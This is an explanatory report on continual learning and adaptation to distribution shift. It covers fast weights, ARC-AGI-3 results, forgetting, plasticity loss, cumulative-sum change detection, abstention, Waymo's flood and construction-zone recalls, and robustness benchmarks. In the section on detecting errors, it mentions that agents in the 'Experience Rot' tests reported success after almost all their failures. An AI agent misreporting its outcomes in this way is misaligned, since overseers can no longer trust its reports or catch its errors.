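Earlier designs usually gave each layer its own fast weights. Cai and colleagues let all layers share one pool, so an early layer can read what a later layer wrote during the previous chunk. They gave both designs the same total memory and compared them on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts. Sharing raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 15.5% at 124 million parameters, and by 2.1 points to 27.9% at 760 million. Performance fell when they blocked reads between layers in the trained models, which supports the view that sharing caused the gains.

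These models are small and their scores are low, and the test measures memory for a long text, not recovery from a change of environment. The fast weights also return to their starting values after each text, which protects the network from lasting damage but means that nothing learned from one text helps with the next.

### Adapting with the weights fixed

In-context learning also protects a model's old abilities, because the model adapts through its input and its weights stay the same. Deleting the input undoes the adaptation. LocoFormer adapted in context to recover after the robot it controlled lost its lower legs.

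A frozen language model can generate its own lessons without outside feedback. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model answers a question, rewrites the question in several ways and answers each version. For questions with one right answer, the method treats the most common answer as correct. It picks the most confident response that gives that answer and the most confident response that doesn't. The model compares the two and writes one rule to follow and one mistake to avoid. The method then retrieves relevant rules for later questions. In one example, about Henry and three friends sharing pizzas, the rules are to count Henry among the people and not to divide by three.

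Zheng and colleagues report better results than the unaided model and several test-time methods. However, majority voting has the same weakness as entropy minimisation. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives five independent responses. The majority is right 84% of the time if each response has a 70% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance. In the second case, the rule produced from the majority answer will usually be wrong. One advantage of written rules over changed weights is that a person can read them and delete the bad ones.

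Adaptation in context can go much further when the environment provides feedback. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with unfamiliar games whose rules a system has to work out by playing. Humans can solve all of them. The revised paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a best score of 0.50% for the frontier models available when the test launched in March. The foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* reports a score of 30.16% for that model in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness in September.

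A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and controls what stays in its input. The Standard harness is the same for every model, so its score is the one to compare with other models' scores. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Both scores come from the same model on the same day, so the 37-point gap comes from the harness. How well a system adapts therefore depends heavily on what it keeps from its earlier attempts and how it presents that record to the model.

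The rise in scores since March is strong evidence that models with fixed weights can learn an unfamiliar environment. Preparation partly explains the rise, since training produced the ability to learn during play. The scores don't show whether a system could keep using what it learned over months of varied work, when its history would be far longer than one game's and some of its notes would be out of date.

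### Losing old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. It happens because a network stores many things in the same weights. Suppose the parcel machine trains only on the new supplier's parcels, with correct answers provided. The best weight for the sticker becomes ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20, so the machine treats the sticker as evidence for the opposite answer and gets 90% of those parcels right. If the old supplier returns, the machine will get only 5% of that supplier's parcels right.

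How much forgetting matters depends on whether old conditions return. Sun and colleagues' online method benefited from being able to forget. But a language model that learned a company's new software and lost its ability to write clear English would be much less useful. Further training can also erode a model's safeguards.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, describes two common workarounds, one of which is to mix old data with new. For the parcel machine, an equal mixture leads back to the padding rule, which prevents the disaster with the old supplier but loses ten points on the new one.

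The other workaround, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If a layer has a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, the method replaces it with W + BA, where B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. The addition has 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W, and removing it restores the original model. According to Transformer, such additions work for small updates but not for large changes in skill. A system with many of them also has to choose the right one for each task.

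Some test-time methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. One such method, EATA, needs about 2,000 samples from the old environment to identify those weights. In the tests with images sorted by class, it scored 49.9% on the vision transformer, slightly above Tent's 47.3%, but it still failed on the ResNet with batch normalisation.

### Losing the ability to learn

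A network can also become worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence. Networks trained with standard methods on long sequences of image-classification and reinforcement-learning tasks gradually got worse at learning, until they learned no better than shallow networks. The paper's remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random values.

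Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined agents that learn only from their current experience. In a simple grid world, an agent had to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones. Training took place in rounds, with a change between rounds:

- The experimenters shuffled the pixels of the image in a new way.
- They replaced the 100 mazes with 100 new ones.
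- They added 100 new mazes and kept the old ones.

In the first two cases, an agent that continued from its old weights performed worse than one that started each round from random weights. This is especially surprising for the replaced mazes, because the new ones came from the same distribution as the old, so experience of similar mazes should have helped. When the agent kept its old mazes, it benefited from some of its earlier learning but generalised less well to unseen mazes than an agent that started afresh.

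Larger weights and more dead units were correlated with greater losses. A dead unit outputs zero for every input, so it passes no learning signal back and can't recover through ordinary training. Juliani and Ash suggest that the underlying problem may be how far the weights move from their initial distribution, though their correlations don't prove it.

Remedies that worked elsewhere often failed here. Resetting only the final layer didn't help under any of the three changes. Plasticity injection, which adds a fresh final layer alongside the old one, did worse than no remedy. More successful methods kept pulling the whole network back towards its initial condition. Regenerative regularisation, for example, adds a penalty

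c · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ is the current set of weights, θ₀ is the initial set and c is the strength of the penalty. "Shrink and perturb" multiplies all the weights by a number below one and adds a little random noise. Combining either of these (the second in a version applied at every step) with layer normalisation prevented the decline in training and improved performance on unseen mazes.

Continuous remedies have a practical advantage over many others because they don't depend on detecting when the environment changes, which a deployed system may be unable to do. But pulling weights back towards a random starting point would be a poor idea for a large language model, because its value lies in what it has already learned. A penalty that pulls the weights towards their state before deployment would protect that knowledge but also limit how much the model could change. Success in small games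 therefore doesn't show that these remedies would work for a large model.

### How near continual learning is

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills without losing old ones. People disagree about how soon developers will achieve it and whether they need to change a model's weights to do so.

Transformer's account covers the debate over continual learning up to about January 2026. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a major bottleneck that developers wouldn't remove within the next few years. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now leads Safe Superintelligence, later agreed that it was a serious limitation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August that some evidence suggested the problem was easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

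The optimists can point to new designs such as Google's Titans, in which a small memory module updates its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. This resembles the fast weights described above. Freezing the main model prevents it from being overwritten, but it also means the main model doesn't learn.

Others think developers can manage without a breakthrough. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that language models could transform the world even without continual learning. The ARC-AGI-3 results have since strengthened this view, because they show a large improvement in learning unfamiliar tasks through context alone.

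That result doesn't answer Patel's objection if the objection concerns work over months instead of single games. An employee who learns a job gradually doesn't have to reread a record of every previous day, whereas a model with a long context or a set of notes has to find and interpret the relevant part of its record each time. The *Experience Rot* tests showed how easily an outdated note can mislead it. Methods that change the weights have other problems. Tent can reinforce errors, self-edits can overwrite earlier knowledge, and long training can make a network harder to teach. A convincing solution would have to avoid all of these problems in one large model over a long period of use. None of the experiments described here tested that, so they support the claim that models can adapt well within a task more strongly than the claim that continual learning is nearly solved.

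## Whether a system can notice the change and choose the right response

Searching a store of gaits, restarting a learner and restoring a model's original parameters all depend on a signal that something has gone wrong. Fixed share works without one, but it makes extra mistakes when the environment is stable.

A system can notice a change and still choose the wrong response. In April 2026, a driverless taxi in Texas detected floodwater on the road ahead and slowed down, but drove into it.

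### Detecting a rise in errors

A system that learns of its mistakes can monitor its own error rate. Some errors happen by chance even when nothing has changed, so a detector has to tell an unlucky run from a real change. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a way to do this for industrial inspection in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). His cumulative-sum detector keeps a running score:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)])

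Here xₜ is the latest result, p₀ gives its probability under the old conditions, and p₁ gives its probability after the change the designer wants to detect. Results that are more likely after the change raise the score, and the others lower it. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long record of success doesn't delay the alarm.

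The parcel machine's error rate rises from 5% to 90% when the supplier changes. Each mistake therefore adds ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 to the score, and each correct answer subtracts ln(0.95/0.10) = 2.25. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 9.21, so four mistakes in a row are enough to trigger it.

That threshold is the natural logarithm of 10,000. If h = ln N, false alarms come at least N rounds apart on average. After the change, the score rises in each round by an average of

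D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

where p₀ and p₁ are now the error rates before and after. This is the KL divergence between the new results and the old ones, and it measures how easy they are to tell apart. The score has to climb to ln N at a rate of D per round, so

delay ≈ ln N / D

| Error rate rises from 5% to | D | Delay with one false alarm per 10,000 rounds | Delay with one per million |
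|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.38 | about 4 rounds | about 6 rounds |
| 10% | 0.021 | about 450 rounds | about 670 rounds |

The small change does more damage before the alarm, causing about 22 extra mistakes over 450 rounds, compared with three or four for the large change. Gary Lorden proved in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) that no detector can have a much shorter worst-case delay when false alarms are rare.

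Raising the detection threshold enough to make false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the delay in noticing a change by only half. A high threshold is therefore a good choice when the response is risky, such as when a robot has to test gaits that may make it fall.

The designer must also choose what size of change to look for. A detector built for a rise to 90% will usually miss a rise to 10%, because its score then falls by 1.74 per round on average. But one built for a rise to 10% detects a rise to 90% in about 15 rounds, which is slower than four rounds but often acceptable. Building the detector for the smallest change that matters, or running several detectors at once, is usually safer. Adding up small pieces of evidence also helps detect gradual changes, such as those Yaman and colleagues' controller missed.

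All these figures assume that the system finds out whether each answer was right. If workers open only one parcel in ten, it takes 40 parcels to get four checks. The agents in the *Experience Rot* tests reported success after almost all their failures, so a detector that relied on their reports would not have raised an alarm.

### What inputs without answers can't settle

A system that gets no feedback can still monitor its inputs. The sticker and the padding conflict on 23% of the old supplier's parcels and 74% of the new one's. A cumulative-sum detector built for that rise would raise an alarm after about 16 parcels, without anyone opening a box. It couldn't show what the change meant, because the same inputs fit two opposite explanations:

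| Explanation | Stickers right | Padding right | Conflicts | Accuracy of following the sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stickers have become misleading | 10% | 80% | 74% | 10% |
| The padding has become misleading | 90% | 20% | 74% | 90% |

Every combination of sticker and padding is equally common under both explanations, so even a million unopened parcels would not help to choose between them. Opening a handful of parcels would help.

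Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the shift, the old labelled data and the new inputs determine a classifier's new accuracy only if they also determine the correct relation between inputs and answers under the new conditions. Estimating how well a model is doing is then as hard as finding the best model for those conditions.

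They also proposed a method that often works in practice, average thresholded confidence:

1. On labelled data from the old environment, find the confidence level below which the share of answers equals the model's error rate. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, 5% of its answers should fall below this level.
2. On unlabelled data from the new environment, count the share of answers below the same level.
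3. Use that share as the estimate of the new error rate.

In tests on several image collections and kinds of shift, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It assumes that the link between confidence and correctness holds after the shift, which is reasonable when images become blurred or come from a new camera.

It is not reasonable for the parcels. The machine has only two levels of confidence, high when the cues agree and lower when they conflict. On the old parcels, the method would count 5 in every 23 conflicts as errors. The cues conflict on 74% of the new parcels, so the method would estimate an error rate of 74% × 5/23 = 16%, or an accuracy of 84%. That is close to the true accuracy if the padding has become misleading, but if the stickers have, the true accuracy is 10%.

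A more modest aim is to recognise inputs of a kind that was absent from training, such as a photograph of an aeroplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm can learn to do this from ordinary examples alone for every possible combination of ordinary and unusual data. One obstacle is that the same input can sometimes come from either source, and ordinary examples can't show how often it comes from the unusual data.

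A flexible enough learner can tell ordinary inputs from unusual ones if the two never overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, because it can in effect list the ordinary inputs and reject everything else. For photographs, that list would be far too long to use, so practical detectors need further assumptions about what makes an input unusual.

Later work has mostly clarified which assumptions detectors rely on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises detectors that use a classifier's uncertainty or internal features. A classifier of cats and dogs learns only what separates cats from dogs, so it may be very confident that an aeroplane with one of those features is a cat or a dog. It may also be unsure about an ordinary but ambiguous dog. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests statistically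 whether accuracy on unlabelled data has fallen by more than a chosen margin. The test still needs estimates of correctness that remain reliable in the new conditions.

Agents pose a further problem because their data can change even when their environment hasn't. Wibowo and colleagues point out that when an agent improves its policy, it visits different states and so collects different data. A detector that monitors only a robot's observations might therefore raise a false alarm when the robot has learned to use another corridor.

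### Weighing known contexts against a new one

Once a system has evidence of a change, it has to decide whether it has met these conditions before. Research on human movement offers a well-developed account of how to do this. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, model a learner that keeps a separate memory for each context it has met. The learner continually estimates the probability of each context, including one it has never met:

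P(context | evidence) ∝ P(context) × P(evidence | context)

The first factor on the right reflects how common the context has been and what came just before. The second reflects how well the context explains the latest sensations and errors.

Suppose the parcel machine has learned that supplier A's stickers are right 95% of the time and supplier B's are right 10% of the time. It assigns each delivery an 80% chance of coming from A, a 15% chance of coming from B and a 5% chance of coming from a new supplier, whose stickers are equally likely to have any accuracy. A worker opens ten parcels from an unmarked delivery.

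| Stickers right out of ten | Supplier A | Supplier B | New supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 98% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 93% | 7% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 94% |

In the last row, the new supplier is the most probable despite its low starting probability, because five correct stickers out of ten would be very unlikely from either known supplier. A system that could only choose the best match among its stored suppliers would have picked supplier B.

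The learner in the model combines the responses stored for all contexts, weighting each by the probability of its context. It updates each memory in the same proportions, so if the delivery almost certainly comes from B, what the machine learns from it barely alters its memory of A. This gives some protection against catastrophic forgetting.

Heald and colleagues tested the model on people who moved a handle while a robotic device pushed their hand sideways. Participants practised for a long time against a push in one direction and then briefly against the opposite push, until they no longer seemed to compensate for the original one. The experimenters then guided the hand along a straight channel and measured the sideways force participants applied. Participants gradually began to compensate for the original push again, without further practice.

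In another version, two trials with the original push brought back strong, lasting compensation. Under a simpler model, in which one memory fades quickly and another slowly, this effect would soon wear off. The result therefore supports the idea that the two trials changed the participants' estimate of which context they were in, more than they taught the participants anything new.

These were simple movements with a few contexts, and the model's calculations become harder as the number of contexts grows. A system that recognises a new context also still needs a way to respond to it. If the parcel machine assigned probabilities of 1% and 5% to its two known contexts and 94% to a new one, it should stop using both stored rules for stickers, but it would still have to learn another rule, rely on the padding or ask for help.

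### When sensing is worth its cost

Detection takes sensors, computation and time, so it may not be worthwhile. Biologists have studied this trade-off in bacteria, which can either sense and respond to their surroundings or vary at random, so that a few cells are already suited to the next environment. *Phenotypic Diversity, Population Growth, and Information in Fluctuating Environments* (Kussell and Leibler, 2005) showed that random variation can be better than sensing when the environment rarely changes.

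A simplified version shows why. Suppose there are two environments and two types of cell. In each environment, one type multiplies by e (about 2.7) per unit of time and the other doesn't grow. The environment changes every τ units of time on average. Cells switch type at random at a rate r, which costs the population in two ways:

- Between changes, a share r of the growth is lost in each unit of time to cells that switch to the wrong type. This adds up to rτ.
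- After a change, only about a share r of the cells are of the right type, and they need roughly ln(1/r) units of time to take over.

The total, rτ + ln(1/r), is lowest when r = 1/τ. The best cells therefore switch about as often as the environment does, and the average cost per unit of time is

(1 + ln τ)/τ

Sensing avoids most of this loss, but the cell has to maintain the sensing machinery all the time. The table is based on the assumptions that this maintenance lowers growth by 2% of the maximum rate and that sensing is otherwise perfect.

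| Average time between changes | Growth lost to random switching | Growth lost to sensing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 2% | Sensing |
| 100 | 5.6% | 2% | Sensing |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 2% | Random switching |

The two disadvantages are equal when changes come about 340 units apart. Sensing would become more favourable if its disadvantage were smaller or the changes were more frequent.

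The same reasoning applies to software that can run many copies or give each stored strategy a small share of the work. It doesn't suit a single robot, which has no copies to carry on if it fails. It also counts only the growth of the whole population and ignores what happens to cells of the wrong type, which would be unacceptable if each member were a car with a passenger in it.

### Stopping or handing over

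A system that can't tell which response is right may be able to decline to act. This is abstention, which includes stopping safely and handing the decision to a person. C. K. Chow analysed the choice in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If an error costs C_error and abstaining costs C_stop, the system should abstain when

chance of error > C_stop / C_error

Suppose a wrongly sorted parcel costs 10 and an inspection by a worker costs 1. The machine should then hand a parcel to the worker whenever its chance of error exceeds 10%. Based on data from the old supplier, that chance is 1% when the sticker and padding agree and 17% when they conflict, so the machine hands over the parcels where they conflict.

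| Average cost per parcel | Machine decides everything | Machine hands over conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Old supplier | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| New supplier | 9.00 | 2.54 |

The rule helps a little before the change and a great deal afterwards, even though the machine's estimates of its own errors are by then badly wrong. It works because the change makes conflicts between the cues much more common. It doesn't help with parcels where the cues agree, and the machine now gets 69% of those wrong.

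The inspections also provide the feedback that a detector needs, so a cautious system can detect sooner that its rule has failed. On conflicting parcels, the sticker's error rate rises from 17% to 97%. About six inspections are then enough to trigger an alarm, with the detector set to allow one false alarm per 10,000 checks.

The drawback is that the worker has to inspect 23% of the old supplier's parcels, most of which the machine would have sorted correctly, and 74% of the new supplier's.

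### Operating limits and updates at Waymo

Developers can also limit in advance where a system may operate. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, repeatedly used such limits in 2026 while it worked on software changes. Its recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, describe failures to notice a hazard and failures to respond to one.

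In the flooding case, the system chose the wrong response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, but continued at a lower speed. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio.

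Waymo restricted its service the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. The recall, filed on 6 May, covered 3,791 vehicles. In the filing, Waymo described the restrictions as an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one.

A limit like this makes the car's own response matter less, but it depends on a timely warning. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Atlanta flooded on 20 May before the weather service had issued a flash-flood advisory (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The company also used other inputs besides these alerts, but they didn't keep its cars out of the water either. One passenger's car got stuck three times, and staff had to reverse it remotely twice. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about how a car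 would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

After the Atlanta floods and forecasts of more heavy rain, Waymo temporarily suspended service in six cities. A wider suspension is safer, but it also prevents many trips that would have gone well.

In construction zones, cars have failed both to notice a change and to respond to it correctly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway works. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The filing attributes this to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

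Waymo restricted freeway driving, began to update the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing down is a useful response to uncertainty because it is less disruptive than stopping and gives the car or a remote worker more time. But it has to lead to a further decision, since the car in San Antonio slowed down and then carried on.

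The update didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The company also suspended freeway service in other states. Its new recall covered 4,488 vehicles and again kept them off freeways while engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

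These counts can't show whether incidents became rarer per mile, because the fleet had grown and they don't include the distance driven. Still, they are evidence that a developer can't assume an update works just because it addresses the known causes. NHTSA is investigating a similar question about school buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped buses happened after the company said it had deployed a remedy.

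Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is correct, it is weak evidence of how well the cars handle closed lanes and floods, because these make up a tiny share of all driving.

### When stopping is dangerous

Chow's rule assigns a known, fixed penalty to stopping, but the harm from stopping depends on where a system stops and how many others stop at the same time. The passenger's car in Atlanta first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety, because the car park it chose was flooded.

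During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's self-driving cars asked for human help faster than people could respond. The cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests built up into a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

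A modest overload is enough to cause long delays. Suppose staff can answer 60 requests a minute from self-driving cars asking them to confirm a decision, and 80 arrive. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait more than three minutes at a junction. Human confirmation works well when cars run into problems independently, but a power cut affects them all at once.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that in an earthquake, flood or fire, hundreds of stationary cars could block emergency responders. The outage also disrupted the mobile networks that remote help relies on. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped cars were blocking one another. Staff may then have to move one car before they can free another, which is difficult if the remote help system treats each car separately.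 Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that cars caused traffic jams again in November 2026, when they couldn't get through the city's flooded streets.

Raising the threshold for stopping when help is scarce can fail badly after a major change. Suppose the new supplier's parcels overwhelm the warehouse's inspectors, and the delays raise the cost of each handover from 1 to 5. Under Chow's rule, the machine should now hand over a parcel only if its chance of error exceeds 50%. Its outdated estimates never go that high, so it sorts every parcel itself, at an average cost of 9.00. Handing over the conflicts would have reduced the average to 5.50, even with the delays. The same change that overloaded the inspectors also made the machine's confidence unreliable, so designers need to set some stopping rules that don't depend on that confidence.

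## Which approach does best under which kind of change

Few direct comparisons cover all four approaches. Most compare a few methods of one type, or one method against doing nothing. How much we can conclude from a result therefore depends on what changed, what each method could observe and how the experimenters measured success.

### Three learning algorithms under five changes

Wibowo and colleagues trained an agent for 400 episodes to reach a goal on a 30 × 30 grid with ten obstacles, seeing only the cells around it. After episode 250, they changed only one of the five parts of the interaction, and the agent kept learning. They tested three standard algorithms, with five runs of each. DQN estimates the value of each action and relearns from stored experience, while A2C and PPO learn only from recent experience.

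The experimenters combined several measurements into a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1:

score = √(F · E) / [1 + (T/H)(1 − G)(1 − E)]

- E is the success rate at the end of the period after the change.
- F is the average success rate after the change, adjusted towards the average before it.
- T is the time the agent took to recover to a target (90% success here), and H is the length of the period (150 episodes). An agent that needed to recover but never did gets T = H.
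- G is the rise from the lowest point to the end.

When the obstacles started to move, for example, DQN had F = 0.844, E = 0.912, T = 91 and G = 0.252. The numerator is then 0.88 and the denominator is 1.04, so the score is about 0.84. Slow recovery lowers the score only slightly here because DQN ended close to perfect.

| Part changed | What the experimenters did | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
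| Starting states | Moved the start from the bottom of the grid to the right side | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | Displaced the agent's view by one cell in both directions | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Carrying out of the policy | Rounded the numbers used to choose actions | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Dynamics | Made the obstacles move one cell per step | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | Made each move cost more, and the goal and obstacles count for less | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

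Each algorithm came first under at least one change. DQN handled moving obstacles better than any other change, while PPO handled them worse than any other. An experimenter would have chosen DQN after testing only moving obstacles, but PPO after testing only the displaced view.

The score has an odd feature. F is

F = B + (A − B)(1 − B)/(2 − B)

where A is the average before the change and B is the average after it. Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time after a change. If one had succeeded 95% of the time before it and the other 60%, F is 0.70 for the first and 0.60 for the second. The agent that lost more gets the higher value. This didn't determine who came first, because the success rate at the end of training gives the same winner under all five changes.

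The experiment also provides almost no information about the first moments after a change. Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate drop separately, but they averaged the success rate over the previous 50 episodes, so a single episode could change it by at most two percentage points.

Five runs are few, and several of the differences between algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs. All three algorithms adapt by updating after the change, so the results can help a designer choose between ways of updating, but not between updating and keeping a store of strategies.

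Policies that stay fixed after training show the same pattern. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark of visual changes for simulated robots and cars. On tasks with a robotic hand, a method called VRL3 succeeded about 90% of the time in training, 61% of the time after a small change of camera, and never when the colours of the scene changed.

Two changes that both alter the starting state can have opposite effects. A driving policy called SVEA scored about 90 in training, 98 in mildly different weather and 3.3 on new road layouts. (The training figures are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published graphs.) Calling SVEA "robust to changes in the starting state" would therefore be too broad. For this reason, Wibowo and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness should cover only the changes tested, and should state how strong they were and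 when they happened.

### Robot arms that face changes before or during a task

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) studies much larger models with similar care. It builds on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks in which a robot arm follows a written instruction, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. Many recent policies succeed on the original tasks more than 90% of the time, but some reach for the usual spot when the target has moved, or carry out the same movements when the instruction is meaningless.

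The benchmark has 22 changes made before the task starts, such as a moved object or a recalibrated camera. Another 20 happen while the robot is working, such as an object moving, an obstacle appearing or a camera failing. The experimenters tested 17 policies on eight tasks, using the developers' released weights with no further training. The policies continued to receive camera images. Success meant completing the task.

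| Policy | No change | Changes before the task | Changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |

Across all 17 policies, success rates fell by an average of 32 percentage points for changes before the task and 26.5 for changes during it. The two sets contain different changes, so these averages don't show that changes during a task are easier. Where the experimenters matched the changes, which timing was harder depended on the kind of change. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the place where it had to put the object moved before the task, but only 29.2% when that place moved during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded 6.3% of the time if they came before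 the task and 60.8% if they came during it, perhaps because it had already done part of the work.

A model with a good average can still fail completely under one kind of change. MolmoAct2 had the best average for changes made before the task began, but it never succeeded under the one such change that affected how the robot carried out its actions. LingBot-VA succeeded 86.7% of the time under the same change.

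The results for broader training are mixed. A version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on LIBERO-Plus, an earlier collection of altered tasks, averaged 59.2% for changes before the task and 63.8% for changes during it. A version trained only on the original tasks did just as well, with 59.3% and 64.3%.

Training on the kinds of change used in the test worked much better. The experimenters fine-tuned π0.5 on five kinds of change, using only ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, and then tested it on other tasks with the same kinds of change. Its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. About two-thirds of that gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a recalibrated camera, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%, well below the 57.1% that Cosmos Policy achieved without any such training. This is good evidence for training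 on changes that designers can foresee, but the experimenters did not test the model on any kind of change missing from the extra training.

The experimenters also tested what a robot should do once a change has happened during a task. They took five policies and compared carrying on as normal with three responses:

- Pausing raised the success rate of four policies by 19 to 28 percentage points, which brought them close to their rates without any change. It lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 16 points.
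- Replaying the movements from a successful run without the change lowered every policy's success rate, by 17 to 41 points.
- Returning the arm to its earlier position made little difference to four policies and lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 32 points.

Pausing may have helped because some of the changes, such as delays and blocked views, can be temporary. But the experimenters imposed the pause, so the policies did not have to detect the change. The replay result points to a risk in storing strategies, since movements that worked before can do harm if the system repeats them without checking that they still suit the situation.

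Looking at the scene more often did not reliably help either. These policies plan several movements at a time. Average success on five difficult changes was 21.6% when they looked again after all of the planned movements, 24.1% after half of them, and 19.2% after an eighth.

Some combinations of changes were far worse than either change alone. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time under one change and 92.5% under another. If the two caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 65% of the time under both together, but its success rate was 12.5%. The other four policies tested on this combination scored between 9.2% and 12.9%. These figures are all close to one in eight, and there were eight tasks, so the combination may have made seven of them almost impossible for any policy. Even so, passing tests of single changes is weak evidence that a robot will cope with several at once.

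### Fixed, restarted and continually updated models

Other experiments do compare approaches, usually in systems whose data drift slowly. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares three ways to run a monitor that predicts when a robot is about to fail. The monitor can stay fixed after training, restart when it detects a change, or keep refitting its final stage as results come in. The paper scores each option by how well the monitor ranks runs that would fail above runs that wouldn't.

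In simulation, the continually refitted monitor ranked failures better than the fixed one in four of five tests, and better than the restarting one in all five. On recordings of real robots, it scored 0.121 higher than the fixed monitor (95% interval 0.077 to 0.162). The simulation evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because the two-sided interval for the difference reached zero in the main test. No monitor was best in every test, and a monitor that only flagged unfamiliar situations came first in one test.

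Restarting probably does poorly under slow drift because it discards what the monitor has learned. It is worthwhile after a change that makes that learning misleading, which slow drift usually doesn't do. Refitting only the final stage keeps most of what the monitor has learned, but it can't fix a fault in the earlier stages.

Industrial data support the same conclusion. A semiconductor plant can estimate a wafer's properties from sensor readings instead of measuring each wafer, but the relation between the two changes as equipment ages. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes a stable main model with two small parts that adapt to each wafer. This design had the best average rank on data from two real sources, where it was compared with both fixed and continually updated methods. The researchers were testing their own method,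 and an average rank doesn't show how large its advantage was.

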